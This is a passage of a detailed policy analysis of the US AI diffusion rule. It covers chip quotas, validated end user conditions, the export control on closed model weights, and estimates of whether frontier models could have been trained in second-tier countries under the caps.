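BIS set no limit on the number of national validated end users in a country. If three Malaysian companies had qualified, together they could have owned 960,000 H100s in 2027, while the country's ordinary licensed buyers shared 50,000. The security requirements and the approval process therefore limited a second-tier country's total more than the published allocation did.

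The rule is inconsistent about whether a company's government needed an arrangement with the United States before the company could get national status. In the section on applications, BIS wrote that US officials "may" seek assurances from the host government first. In the list of conditions at the end of the rule, BIS required an arrangement for second-tier companies but not for first-tier ones. Under the stricter version, a Malaysian company with an excellent data center could have been ineligible because its government had no arrangement, while a French company building next door qualified.

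### Universal validated end users

First-tier companies could apply for universal status, a single approval to build data centers anywhere outside the third tier. BIS intended to decide on complete applications within 30 days where appropriate. An approved company had to notify BIS 180 days before chips went to a new data center and 60 days before moving chips between countries. BIS could still require a licence for such a move.

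There was no fixed quota. BIS limited the share of a company's computing power that could be in each place:

- at least 75 percent in first-tier countries;
- at most 7 percent in any one second-tier country;
- for companies with US headquarters, at least 50 percent in the United States.

BIS calculated these shares from the TPP of all advanced AI chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. Chips they rented from others did not count. An American company with 2 million H100-equivalents would have had to keep at least 1.5 million in the first tier, including at least 1 million in the United States. It could have put up to 500,000 in the second tier, but no more than 140,000 in any one country, so it would have needed at least four countries to place all 500,000.

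The rule kept computing power within the group of allies, but only American companies had to keep a fixed share of theirs in their own country. Companies from the other first-tier countries had no such minimum, so a French company could have installed most of its chips in Norway or the United States.

The percentages favoured companies with large fleets, because the more chips a company had in the first tier, the more it could install abroad. A company needed about 857,000 H100-equivalents worldwide before it could put 60,000 in one second-tier country, and would have needed almost 4.6 million to match the 320,000 that national status would allow in 2027. Universal status was therefore most useful to a company that wanted to serve customers in many countries without applying in each. A company that wanted a single large cluster might have done better with national status, because the percentages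 applied only to companies with universal status.

### The security conditions

Validated end users of both kinds had to meet a long list of conditions on ownership, suppliers, buildings and staff. BIS applied many of them to the whole corporate group, including parents and subsidiaries.

Applicants could not have ties to military or military-intelligence organisations as the export regulations define them, and BIS counted joint research as a tie. They had to show that they did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from third-tier companies, or on equipment that US telecoms regulators consider a security risk. G42 had made similar concessions when it agreed to remove its Huawei equipment. Even foreign applicants had to follow the restrictions on US investment in Chinese technology. Applicants also had to tell the US government about joint ventures with third-tier companies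 and investments from third-tier countries, except for very small stakes in companies listed on first-tier stock exchanges.

BIS required the data centers to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for unclassified data in commercial cloud services, along with some additional controls. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year. The rooms containing the main servers could not have windows, and the site needed either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a response time of 15 minutes. Operators also needed hardware and software to detect tampering with the chips, and a plan to prevent their seizure.

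The company also had to protect the chips in transit, record who held them at each stage, and report any loss or theft to BIS within 30 days. It needed a disposal procedure so that discarded chips would not end up in someone else's cluster.

People who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of a third-tier country could not have unescorted access to a data center. Those who had worked for a company from such a country needed additional checks. These checks could have affected many engineers, since they applied to former employees of any Chinese technology company.

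Operators had until 15 January 2026 to meet the main requirements on data-center security, cybersecurity and staff. From the start, they had to promise not to transfer chips to third-tier companies and not to let anyone use the chips for unlawful surveillance, censorship or other human rights abuses. They also accepted restrictions on training and storing the most capable models. Their half-yearly reports had to give the number and type of chips at each site, including chips received but not yet installed. BIS could withdraw the status of a company that broke the conditions.

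National validated end users had more obligations than universal ones. They had to give BIS a list of current and potential customers when they applied, unless the law prevented it, and a list of current customers in each half-yearly report. BIS could also add requirements based on the country's risks, which it promised not to do when it granted universal status.

They also had to explain how they would show that the chips had stayed in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring how quickly the chips responded to signals from secure servers nearby. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. This can show that a chip in Malaysia has not been moved to Beijing, but ruling out a move across the border to Singapore would require a much closer server and a much faster response.

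### Three buyers in Malaysia

Suppose an American cloud company, a French company and a Malaysian company each wanted to install 60,000 H100s in Malaysia in the second quarter of 2025, with the rule in force. The American company owned 1 million H100-equivalents, most of them in the United States and the rest in allied countries. The French company owned 100,000, all in Europe, and the Malaysian company had none. No one had yet used any of Malaysia's allocation.

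| Route | American company | French company | Malaysian company |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-tier exception | No | No | No |
| Small orders | 1,700 a year | 1,700 a year | 1,700 a year |
| Ordinary licence | Limit unclear | Limit unclear | 50,000, shared with other buyers |
| National status | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000, perhaps only if Malaysia had an arrangement with the United States |
| Universal status | About 75,000 | About 7,500 | Not eligible |

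The American company could have used universal status. After the purchase it would have owned 1.06 million H100-equivalents, with 5.7 percent of them in Malaysia, and it would have met the other two requirements easily. An American company that started with half as many chips would have reached the 7 percent limit after installing about 37,600 H100s in Malaysia.

The French company could also have obtained universal status, but the same 7 percent limit would have capped it at about 7,500 chips. To install all 60,000, it could have applied instead for national status in Malaysia, which had a quota of exactly 60,000 for that quarter. A quarter earlier, the quota would have been 40,000, and the company would have had to wait to install the rest. An ordinary licence might also have worked, but the company would have had to rely on BIS's unclear text, and its chips would probably have used up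 the allocation for everyone else in Malaysia.

The Malaysian company had the same national quota as the French one. But if the Malaysian government had no arrangement with the United States, BIS could have rejected the company's application however good its security was. The company could then have bought chips only under an ordinary licence or through small orders. Even if it had taken Malaysia's entire allocation and the maximum in small orders every year, it would have had only about 55,000 H100s at the end of 2027. Government assurances could have raised the allocation to 100,000. The company could then have bought all 60,000, as long as other licensed buyers took no more than 40,000.

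## How did the rule control the weights of closed models?

The chip quotas limited where companies could train frontier models. To limit where companies could send the finished models, BIS also created export classification 4E091, the first US export control on model weights. It covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Companies from first-tier countries could receive these weights without a licence if they stored them securely, but BIS would normally have refused a licence for anyone else. BIS never enforced the control and removed it in November 2026.

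Closed models usually have safeguards that stop them from helping users make, for example, biological weapons. BIS pointed out that people who have the weights can remove these safeguards more easily. It considered even one theft extremely dangerous, because a terrorist group that obtained the weights might permanently gain all the model's capabilities.

BIS used the number of training operations as a stand-in for capability because, for a given design, models trained with more computing power generally perform better. Developers also fix a computing budget before training, so they would have known in advance whether a model would cross the threshold. BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because models trained with fewer were already stored all over the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. US government experts expected the next generation, trained with around 10^26 operations,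 to make dangerous activities much easier. BIS said it would consider better measures of capability if they became available.

### Counting operations

The total included pre-training (the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data) and all later training. It did not include collecting or selecting the data.

BIS illustrated the count with a very simple network. For each piece of training data, the computer uses every weight in one multiply-accumulate operation to produce an output, and in two more to work out how to adjust the weights. Counted as two operations each, as in the TPP formula, these make six per weight:

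operations = 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of data, which in a language model are tokens (words or parts of words). A model of this kind with 1 trillion weights would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

BIS added a special rule for data that another model had generated. It applied if more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model. The developer then had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add all the operations used to train it.

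This could have brought very small models under the control, because developers often train a small model on the output of their largest one. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens takes about 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold. But if a fifth of those tokens came from a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the small model would also have been counted as using slightly more than 2 × 10^26 operations. The same rule applied to a foreign company that trained a model on answers it had bought through an API, although the company might not have known how much computing power was used to train the larger model.

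### Fine-tuned models and the moving threshold

Many companies fine-tune an open-weight model, meaning they train it further for a particular purpose. BIS did not want to discourage this, so the rule covered a closed model derived from an open-weight one only if the extra training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25 percent of a moving threshold described below.

The figures in the regulation itself are binding, but other figures have been published. BIS gave 2 × 10^25 in its preamble, and *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, gives 10^25 and 10 percent.

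Suppose a company downloaded an open model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations. If the company trained it with another 2 × 10^25, the total would reach 10^26, but the new weights would not be controlled. If it used another 3 × 10^25 instead, the new weights would need a licence unless the company published them.

BIS also anticipated that open models would improve. It exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would require to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks. If matching that model would take 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer would be exempt, and the allowance for fine-tuning open models would rise to 7.5 × 10^25 operations. BIS wrote that the threshold should not fall as training methods improved, so that exporters could rely on it.

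This exemption existed because nobody would bother to steal a closed model if they could download a better one. But the test compared training operations rather than capability. A developer with efficient secret methods could have used 2.9 × 10^26 operations to train a model much better than anything published, and still have exported it freely. BIS knew that such methods existed, since it cited them in the preamble as one reason closed models were ahead. The test could also err in the other direction. If a developer published a strong model together with a very efficient way to train it, matching that model might take fewer than 10^26 operations, and the threshold would not move.

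An exporter could classify its own model by relying on guidance from BIS, or on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. It could also ask BIS for a decision.

### Why published weights were exempt

US export controls generally do not apply to published information, and BIS likewise left published weights uncontrolled. It also argued that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. Small research groups use them to study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small companies had built many of the leading translation applications on them. Governments and independent researchers can examine an open model's dangers without the developer's cooperation.

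In January 2025, BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, because the open models' developers had used less computing power and lacked some of the closed developers' methods. It promised to keep watching the risks.

A developer could therefore avoid the control by publishing its model. An American company would have needed a licence to send controlled weights to one bank in Brazil, but not to post them online for everyone, including the Chinese armed forces. BIS evidently intended this, because its conditions for validated end users ended by stating that they did not prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". WilmerHale notes that a model's licence terms could affect whether it counted as published. The main deterrent to publishing was commercial, since a company that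 publishes its best model gives up much of what it could charge for access.

A control on closed weights matters less when strong open models are available to everyone. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and trailed the best closed models by some months. A company that could not get the weights of an American model could therefore download a Chinese one about as good as the American models of some months earlier. The United States could not use 4E091 to prevent this. Even if a Chinese developer had trained its model on Nvidia chips, the control would have stopped applying to the weights once the developer published them.

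The objection is strong if the goal is to keep a capability from other countries permanently, but BIS did not claim that it could do this. It wrote that controls on general-purpose models behind the frontier would be ineffective, and the moving threshold was meant to release those models from control. A delay of some months can still be useful if, for example, a new model is much better at finding software flaws and companies need time to fix them. But the control also gave foreign companies that wanted to run a model on their own servers a reason to choose a Chinese one.

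### Models trained abroad

BIS believed that nobody could train a model with 10^26 operations without advanced AI chips, and it found that many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology. It therefore wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights, which treated a data center much like a chip factory. The weights were the product, and the chips and servers counted as "major components" of the plant that produced them. If US export controls covered those components, they also covered the weights, wherever the developer sent them.

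The weights remained under US control even if the developer later changed them, for example by fine-tuning them on other chips or quantizing them. Quantizing means storing the numbers less precisely so that the model needs less memory.

Under this foreign direct product rule, a developer needed a licence or a licence exception to send a model's weights to another country or to a new user in the same country. The rule did not forbid anyone to train a model or require a licence to keep one where it was.

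### Who could receive the weights

The licence exception for first-tier companies also covered weights, on different terms from chips. A first-tier company could receive controlled weights anywhere outside the third tier, so Microsoft could have sent a model to its own data center in Malaysia. The receiving data center had to meet the building, cybersecurity and staff standards for validated end users, even if its operator was not one.

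Some of these standards applied specifically to weights. The operator had to store them on devices that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If someone could extract the whole model through a connection in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, well-secured API. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 1 trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, so this restriction would have applied to any connection that allowed more than about 130 kilobytes a second.

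The only paragraph of the regulation that authorises the export of weights under the exception also contains the storage condition, so the condition would have applied in London, which is in the first tier, as well as in Kuala Lumpur. WilmerHale, however, describes the storage standards as a condition for facilities outside the first tier. Unlike exporters of large quantities of chips, exporters of weights did not have to collect a certificate from the recipient or send one to BIS. BIS would therefore have known less about where first-tier companies kept models than about who was buying chips.

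Legally, a company also exports technology when it shows that technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States. BIS waived the weights licence for permanent regular employees of first-tier companies, so an American developer did not need a licence for each foreign engineer on its staff.

Exporters needed a licence where the exception did not apply, and law firms disagreed about how BIS would judge applications. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) says BIS would presume denial for every application, while Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) says it generally would. Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025) reports a presumption of approval for first-tier countries and of denial for the rest.

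The disagreement comes from the preamble, where BIS first wrote that it would presume denial for "every license application" and then, a page later, that it would presume approval for first-tier destinations. The regulation settles most of the question. Under section 742.6(b)(14), the presumption of denial applied only to recipients that were headquartered, or had an ultimate parent headquartered, outside the first tier, regardless of where the weights were going.

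The section gives no presumption for first-tier recipients. Most would not have needed a licence, but a few would have, such as an American company sending weights to its office in Shanghai. The preamble suggests that BIS would have presumed denial in that case because of the destination.

### A model trained in India

Suppose an Indian company trained a closed model in Mumbai with 2 × 10^26 operations, on Nvidia chips it had bought before 2025. No published model was good enough to raise the threshold. The company and its data center were both outside the United States, but the chips were under US export controls, so the weights were too.

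| What the company did next | Licence needed? | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the model in Mumbai and sold access through an API | No | Allowed |
| Copied the weights to its own data center in Brazil | Yes | Denial |
| Copied the weights to its own subsidiary in Germany | Yes | Denial |
| Sold the weights to another Indian company in Mumbai | Yes | Denial |
| Sold the weights to a German company with a secure data center in Germany | No, under the exception | Allowed |
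| Sold the weights to a French company with a secure data center in Mumbai | No, under the exception | Allowed |
| Published the weights | No | Allowed |

The German subsidiary shows why the wording of the licensing policy mattered. On Wiley's reading, BIS would have presumed approval because Germany was in the first tier, but under the regulation it would have presumed denial because the parent company was Indian.

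The Indian company could also have sold its model to a French competitor in the same city without a licence, but not to an Indian one. In the chip rules, BIS also trusted first-tier companies more than others in the same place. The distinction would have been harder to justify to the Indian government for models than for chips, since the developer, the buyer and the data center were all Indian and only the chips were American.

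BIS would have had trouble detecting such a transfer, because a file sent to Brazil doesn't pass through customs. The agency's main leverage would have been the company's need for more American chips.

### Training on rented chips

BIS left its 2009 interpretation of remote access in place, so a foreign company that could not buy enough chips could still have rented them. But BIS added restrictions on renting out chips to train controlled models.

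One control was in the certificate that first-tier companies signed to buy chips under the licence exception. They agreed that, without BIS's permission, they would not rent out those chips for training a 4E091 model for any company that was located or headquartered outside the first tier, or whose ultimate parent was. A German cloud company would have needed permission to rent them to an Indian customer for training such a model, even if the chips and the weights stayed in Frankfurt.

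The preamble and the certificate describe the buyer's promise differently. In the preamble, BIS referred to access "sufficient to train" a controlled model, which might have barred a cloud company from renting a very large cluster to an Indian company for weather forecasting. In the certificate, it referred only to access "for training" such models. Under that wording, the cloud company could have rented out the cluster, but it would have needed some way to know what its customer was doing. The promise covered only chips bought under the exception, not those the company already had.

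Validated end users accepted a wider restriction. They needed BIS's permission to train a controlled model for a company headquartered outside the first tier, whichever of their chips they used, or to train one in a second-tier country, even for themselves. An American cloud company with universal status could have installed 100,000 H100s in Malaysia, but it would have needed permission to do any part of a controlled model's training there. It could have fine-tuned an existing controlled model without permission if this took no more than 25 percent of the original training operations.

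For other cloud companies, BIS added a warning, red flag 28, to its "Know Your Customer" guidance, which lists signs that a deal may lead to a breach of export controls. The warning addressed a gap in the law. If the US subsidiary of an Indian company rented a cluster in Virginia and trained a model there, no export would occur until the subsidiary sent the weights to its parent in India. By then, the cloud company would have finished its work.

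BIS told cloud companies to ask such customers whether they intended to export the model. If so, the cloud company had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply. If the customer exported the weights without a required licence, BIS wrote, the cloud company "will have aided and abetted in a violation". In the preamble, BIS said only that the company "may have" done so, and described the warning as meant for American providers serving US subsidiaries of foreign companies. The red flag itself covers any customer headquartered outside the first tier.

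WilmerHale took the warning seriously because aiding a violation is a strict liability offence, so the government does not have to prove intent. Cloud companies still did not count as exporters of their customers' data, but they could now be punished for helping a customer export it. The red flag did not prohibit the rental, though, and BIS did not say what a cloud company should do if it suspected a customer was lying about its plans.

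These restrictions left most remote use unrestricted, including use through apps and APIs. Companies could also rent chips for inference, which means running a finished model. BIS told validated end users that it would prohibit this only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

Companies, including Chinese ones, could also still rent chips to train smaller models. Unless some other restriction applied, a Chinese developer could have rented an American company's cluster and trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. BIS restricted this kind of access only with the November 2026 rule. According to Morrison Foerster, that rule required a licence for data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, whatever the size of the model.

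## Could a frontier model have been trained in a second-tier country under the caps?

In early 2025, a frontier model could have been trained in a second-tier country, at least in theory. A company that obtained the country's whole allocation, about 50,000 H100s, could have taken less than two months to train a model as large as any then released. But it could not have kept up for long, because by November 2026 the largest American data center had the computing power of almost 1.5 million H100s, while the allocation would still have been about 50,000.

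### From chips to training runs

The length of a training run follows from four numbers:

days = operations ÷ (chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × 86,400)

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. If the developer achieves 40 percent of that speed in practice, a share known as utilisation, 50,000 chips perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations after 5 million seconds, or 58 days.

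| Limit | H100s | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^27 operations | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, one year's maximum | 1,700 | 4.7 years | 47 years | 5 × 10^24 |
| National validated end user, early 2025 | 40,000 | 72 days | 24 months | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Country allocation | 50,000 | 58 days | 19 months | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Country allocation, doubled | 100,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 3.1 × 10^26 |
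| National validated end user, 2027 | 320,000 | 9 days | 90 days | 1.0 × 10^27 |

A buyer could have done somewhat better with small orders than the first row indicates. If it had ordered the maximum every January and kept all the chips running, it would have reached 10^26 operations in about two and a half years.

The result depends most on utilisation. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent for the main stage of training at two Chinese developers. At 15 percent, 50,000 H100s would take five months to perform 10^26 operations. Utilisation is even lower in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores. But a developer that can train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones could finish much sooner on the same chips.

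Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are inefficient, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. In nine months, 50,000 H100s could perform about 4.7 × 10^26 operations, which is a reasonable ceiling for a single run under the country allocation.

A rich government or company could have afforded to train a frontier model. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost between $100 million and $210 million at the rental prices Denain and Wu assume.

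The rule's other conditions mattered more than the caps. Validated end users needed permission to train controlled models in second-tier countries, while buyers with ordinary licences needed it only if BIS wrote that condition into the licence. A company with 320,000 approved chips might therefore have been less free to train a frontier model than one with 50,000 licensed chips.

### How fast the frontier moved

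When BIS issued the rule, the country allocation was large compared with the computing power used to train existing models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024. Fifty thousand H100s could have trained these models in 12 and 22 days, respectively.

In February 2025, weeks after the rule was published, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3. It was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations in training, at 4.6 × 10^26. The same run would have taken almost nine months on 50,000 H100s, so an American model had already reached the practical limit of what a country could train under its allocation before companies had to comply with the rule.

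According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued from Grok 3, the largest training runs would have used about 2 × 10^27 operations by early 2026 and 10^28 by early 2027. A developer with a fixed number of chips would fall behind by another factor of five every year.

Estimates for individual models are less certain after mid-2025 because developers publish little about their training. Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known. The size of the final run is also an imperfect guide to how advanced a model is. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less computing power for the final training of GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, although its total spending on research computing was rising.

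Data centers are easier to measure, because Epoch AI can use satellite images and building permits. It found that the record size had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The table compares the record with the limits BIS had set for the same dates. The November 2026 figure is Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2, in Memphis, which belongs to xAI's successor, SpaceXAI.

| Date | Largest known AI data center (H100-equivalents) | National validated end user's quota | Country allocation |
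|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 100,000 | 40,000 (40%) | 50,000 (50%) |
| October 2025 | 370,000 | 100,000 (27%) | 50,000 (14%) |
| May 2026 | 760,000 | 170,000 (22%) | 50,000 (7%) |
| November 2026 | 1,475,000 | 270,000 (18%) | 50,000 (3%) |

A data center usually has more capacity than one training run uses, since developers also run experiments and serve customers there. The comparison still gives a rough idea of how restrictive the limits would have been over time.

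Because of the planned 12-month lag, the national quota for any quarter also implies BIS's forecast of the size of frontier clusters a year earlier. The quota for late 2025 was 100,000 H100s, exactly the size of the largest data center in late 2024, so BIS evidently knew the current state of the industry well. But the quota for 2027 implied frontier clusters of about 320,000 H100s in 2026, and the largest data center had already passed that size in October 2025.

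The lag would therefore have grown. A company that filled its national quota in the last quarter of 2025 would have been 13 to 16 months behind the largest American site. A year later the lag would have been 15 to 18 months, and by the end of 2027 more than two years, unless BIS had raised the limits. For buyers under the country allocation, which did not rise, the lag would already have been more than two years by November 2026.

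The national quotas would still have allowed very large training runs. According to Josh You of Epoch, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a run of 10^27 operations needs at least 200,000 GPUs (the type of chip that includes the H100). A national validated end user could have owned that many from the third quarter of 2026, about a year after Grok 4 came out. That would have been enough to train a model twice the size of Grok 4.

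### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model in December 2024, less than three weeks before BIS issued the rule. The company reported training the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had designed for China. Denain and Wu note that the H800 has worse memory and slower links than the H100 but the same peak speed. The cluster therefore comes to about 32 million TPP, which is above the small-order limit of 26.9 million a year. A university in Brazil could have bought 1,700 H100s in December and the other 348 in January, all without a licence.

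V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the weights in use, the formula for training operations gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek's training run used a thirtieth of the compute threshold for controlled weights. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours in total, or 57 days on its cluster, which implies a utilisation of about 35 percent. A buyer with 1,700 H100s could have done the same work in 68 days.

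DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI estimates that training those two models took 3.8 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 operations, more than ten times as many as for V3. The real difference may be smaller, because Epoch inferred these figures largely from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on DeepSeek's previous model, the estimate was nearly five times too high because the model was unusually efficient. OpenAI and Anthropic may have used efficient methods too.

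DeepSeek also needed more computing power than the cluster provided. Its published cost left out earlier research and experiments, and its parent company had previously built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The A100s add roughly 3,200 H100-equivalents, bringing the total to about 5,200. That equals about three years of small orders, or a tenth of one country's allocation.

BIS had described the small-order limit as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". DeepSeek's V3 makes that look too confident if "most advanced" means the models of mid-2024. But GPT-4o was seven months old when V3 matched it, and OpenAI had since released o1, a stronger model. DeepSeek had shown that a skilled developer with few chips could follow the leaders closely, but not that it could take the lead.

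Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 is a similar case from 2026. According to technical notes by Lockwood, the model has 1 trillion weights, uses 35 billion of them at a time, and was trained on about 33.5 trillion tokens. By the same formula, training took about 7 × 10^24 operations. Microsoft used 8,192 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, equivalent to roughly 20,000 H100s, which is less than half of a country allocation. The same training would have taken four months on 1,700 H100s.

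Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its MAI-Thinking-1 model, built on this base, is competitive with Anthropic's mid-range model, Sonnet 4.6, on a wide range of benchmarks. The calculation leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced the final model, but a second-tier buyer under an ordinary licence could still have owned enough chips for the main stage of training a good model in 2026.

### Doing more with the same chips

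Better training methods would have helped developers under the caps. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues such methods and estimates the computing power used to develop each one. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. The paper concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. But its evidence comes from methods that outsiders can study, and leading developers keep some of theirs secret.

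If better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of capability by two thirds every year, a developer with 50,000 H100s could by 2027 train a model that would have required nine times as many operations in 2025. But American developers could use the same methods on far more chips, so the capped developer would still fall behind. The caps could therefore have helped the US stay ahead despite the gains in efficiency, but they could only have delayed a foreign developer from reaching a particular dangerous capability.

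Developers can also improve a model by training it to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek did this with R1, which it built on V3 and released in January 2025. It later reported that the additional training took about 147,000 chip-hours, around 5 percent of what V3 had needed. But every answer then requires more computing power, so a developer with few chips might be able to train such a model but have trouble serving many customers.

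Another method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic accused the Chinese developer MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose, according to Denain and Wu. The diffusion rule did not restrict access to APIs, so developers in second-tier countries could have done the same, although they might have broken the provider's terms of use. Distillation lets a developer skip many costly experiments, but it requires someone else to have trained a better model first, so it helps a developer catch up rather than take the lead.

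A developer could skip most of the training by starting from an open-weight model. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. That is about half the lag BIS had planned for second-tier clusters.

### Combining chips

The calculations for the country allocation assume that one company gets all of it. Nothing in the published terms prevented this, so the first large buyer could have left other companies to rely on small orders or validated status. A government that wanted a national AI developer might have encouraged this. If several companies had shared the allocation, none could have come close to 50,000 H100s without pooling their chips.

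A developer could also have tried to train one model across several countries. A company with national status in four countries could have owned 1.28 million H100s in 2027, close to the size of the largest American data center in November 2026. It would have needed four approvals, plus permission for the training itself. Small buyers could have pooled their chips if they belonged to different corporate groups.

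Training at several sites is practical. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as models trained across multiple clusters. The main difficulty is communication. In ordinary training, each site works on different data, and the sites must combine their adjustments to the weights before the next step. For a model with 1 trillion weights at 16 bits each, this means sending about 2 terabytes at each step. Sending that over a connection of 1 terabit a second would take 16 seconds, during which many of the chips might be idle.

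Developers can reduce this traffic by letting each site train alone between synchronisations. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind showed with small language models that sites could synchronise once every 500 steps and lose little quality. In late 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect used a similar method to train a model with 10 billion weights on computers on three continents. That run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26, so it is weak evidence about frontier models.

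Large companies with good private networks could probably have trained across borders by 2026, though somewhat less efficiently. Thirty universities with 1,700 chips each would have found it much harder, because they would have needed fast links, compatible hardware and agreement on what to train.

### Experiments and customers

Developers use most of their computing power for work other than the final training run. Denain and Wu compared three developers' spending on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of training the models they released. The final runs accounted for about 10 percent of that spending at OpenAI, 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, data generation and unreleased models.

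This makes the country allocation look smaller, but still useful. In a year, 50,000 H100s can perform about 6.3 × 10^26 operations. If 10 to 23 percent of that goes into a final run, the model uses 6 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The same calculation for 320,000 H100s gives 4 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^26, so a company with the full national quota in 2027 might have trained a model with about as much compute as Grok 4. These figures are rough, because the percentages are shares of spending and chips are usually busier during a final run than during experiments.

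At a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour, the $141 million that MiniMax spent in a year would have paid for 5,400 to 10,700 chips running continuously, and Z.ai's $216 million would have paid for 8,200 to 16,400. Companies like these could have operated under a country allocation. A company in India or Brazil that spent as much as OpenAI did in 2024 would have exceeded it, since $5 billion would have paid for at least 190,000 chips.

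A developer also needs chips to serve its customers. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power for research, training and inference together. The rule did not restrict renting chips for inference, so a second-tier developer could have served its customers with chips rented abroad and kept its own for training. But its income would then have depended on foreign cloud companies.

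These demands strengthen the case that the caps would have kept second-tier developers behind, even those that could complete one large run. BIS may have wanted only that, in which case a run of 10^26 operations in Malaysia in 2026 would not have meant the policy had failed. The more serious problem for BIS was that a lag in chips did not guarantee an equal lag in capability. DeepSeek-V3 trailed GPT-4o by about seven months, with a cluster about one-fiftieth the size of the largest at the time.

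### Forecasts for individual countries

Analysts published few forecasts of how the rule would affect computing capacity in particular countries. CSIS expected the caps to affect Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and to keep them a generation behind. That follows from how BIS set the quotas, combined with these countries' ambitions.

SemiAnalysis expected the rule to benefit Google, Microsoft and Amazon at the expense of foreign cloud companies, and warned that Malaysia could be left with data centers that lacked enough chips to fill them. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 50,000 need about 70 megawatts. Dylan Patel estimated that Malaysia had recently added three gigawatts of data center capacity, which is more than 40 times as much. Not all of that capacity was for AI, and approved companies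 could have filled some of it outside the allocation.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) forecast that the United States would probably lead in AI supercomputers for at least another six years because of its strength in AI development and cloud computing and its control of key parts of the chip supply chain. The paper identified electricity supply as a significant challenge. The diffusion rule was only one of the policies the paper considered, so the forecast does not isolate the rule's effect.

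Nobody could test these forecasts because the caps never applied, but later construction shows where the caps might have mattered. Epoch AI estimates that DayOne's Nusajaya data center in Malaysia grew from 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 280,000 in January 2026. A single company's national quota would by then have been 120,000, so the site would have needed at least three approved owners, or a cloud company with universal status and a very large fleet elsewhere.

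Epoch expected G42's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, which is meant for OpenAI, to have 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026. If BIS had approved G42, that would have fit just within the company's national quota of 270,000. The 2 million planned for January 2028 would have been more than six times the quota for 2027.

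## Who supported the rule, who opposed it, and how well did their arguments hold?

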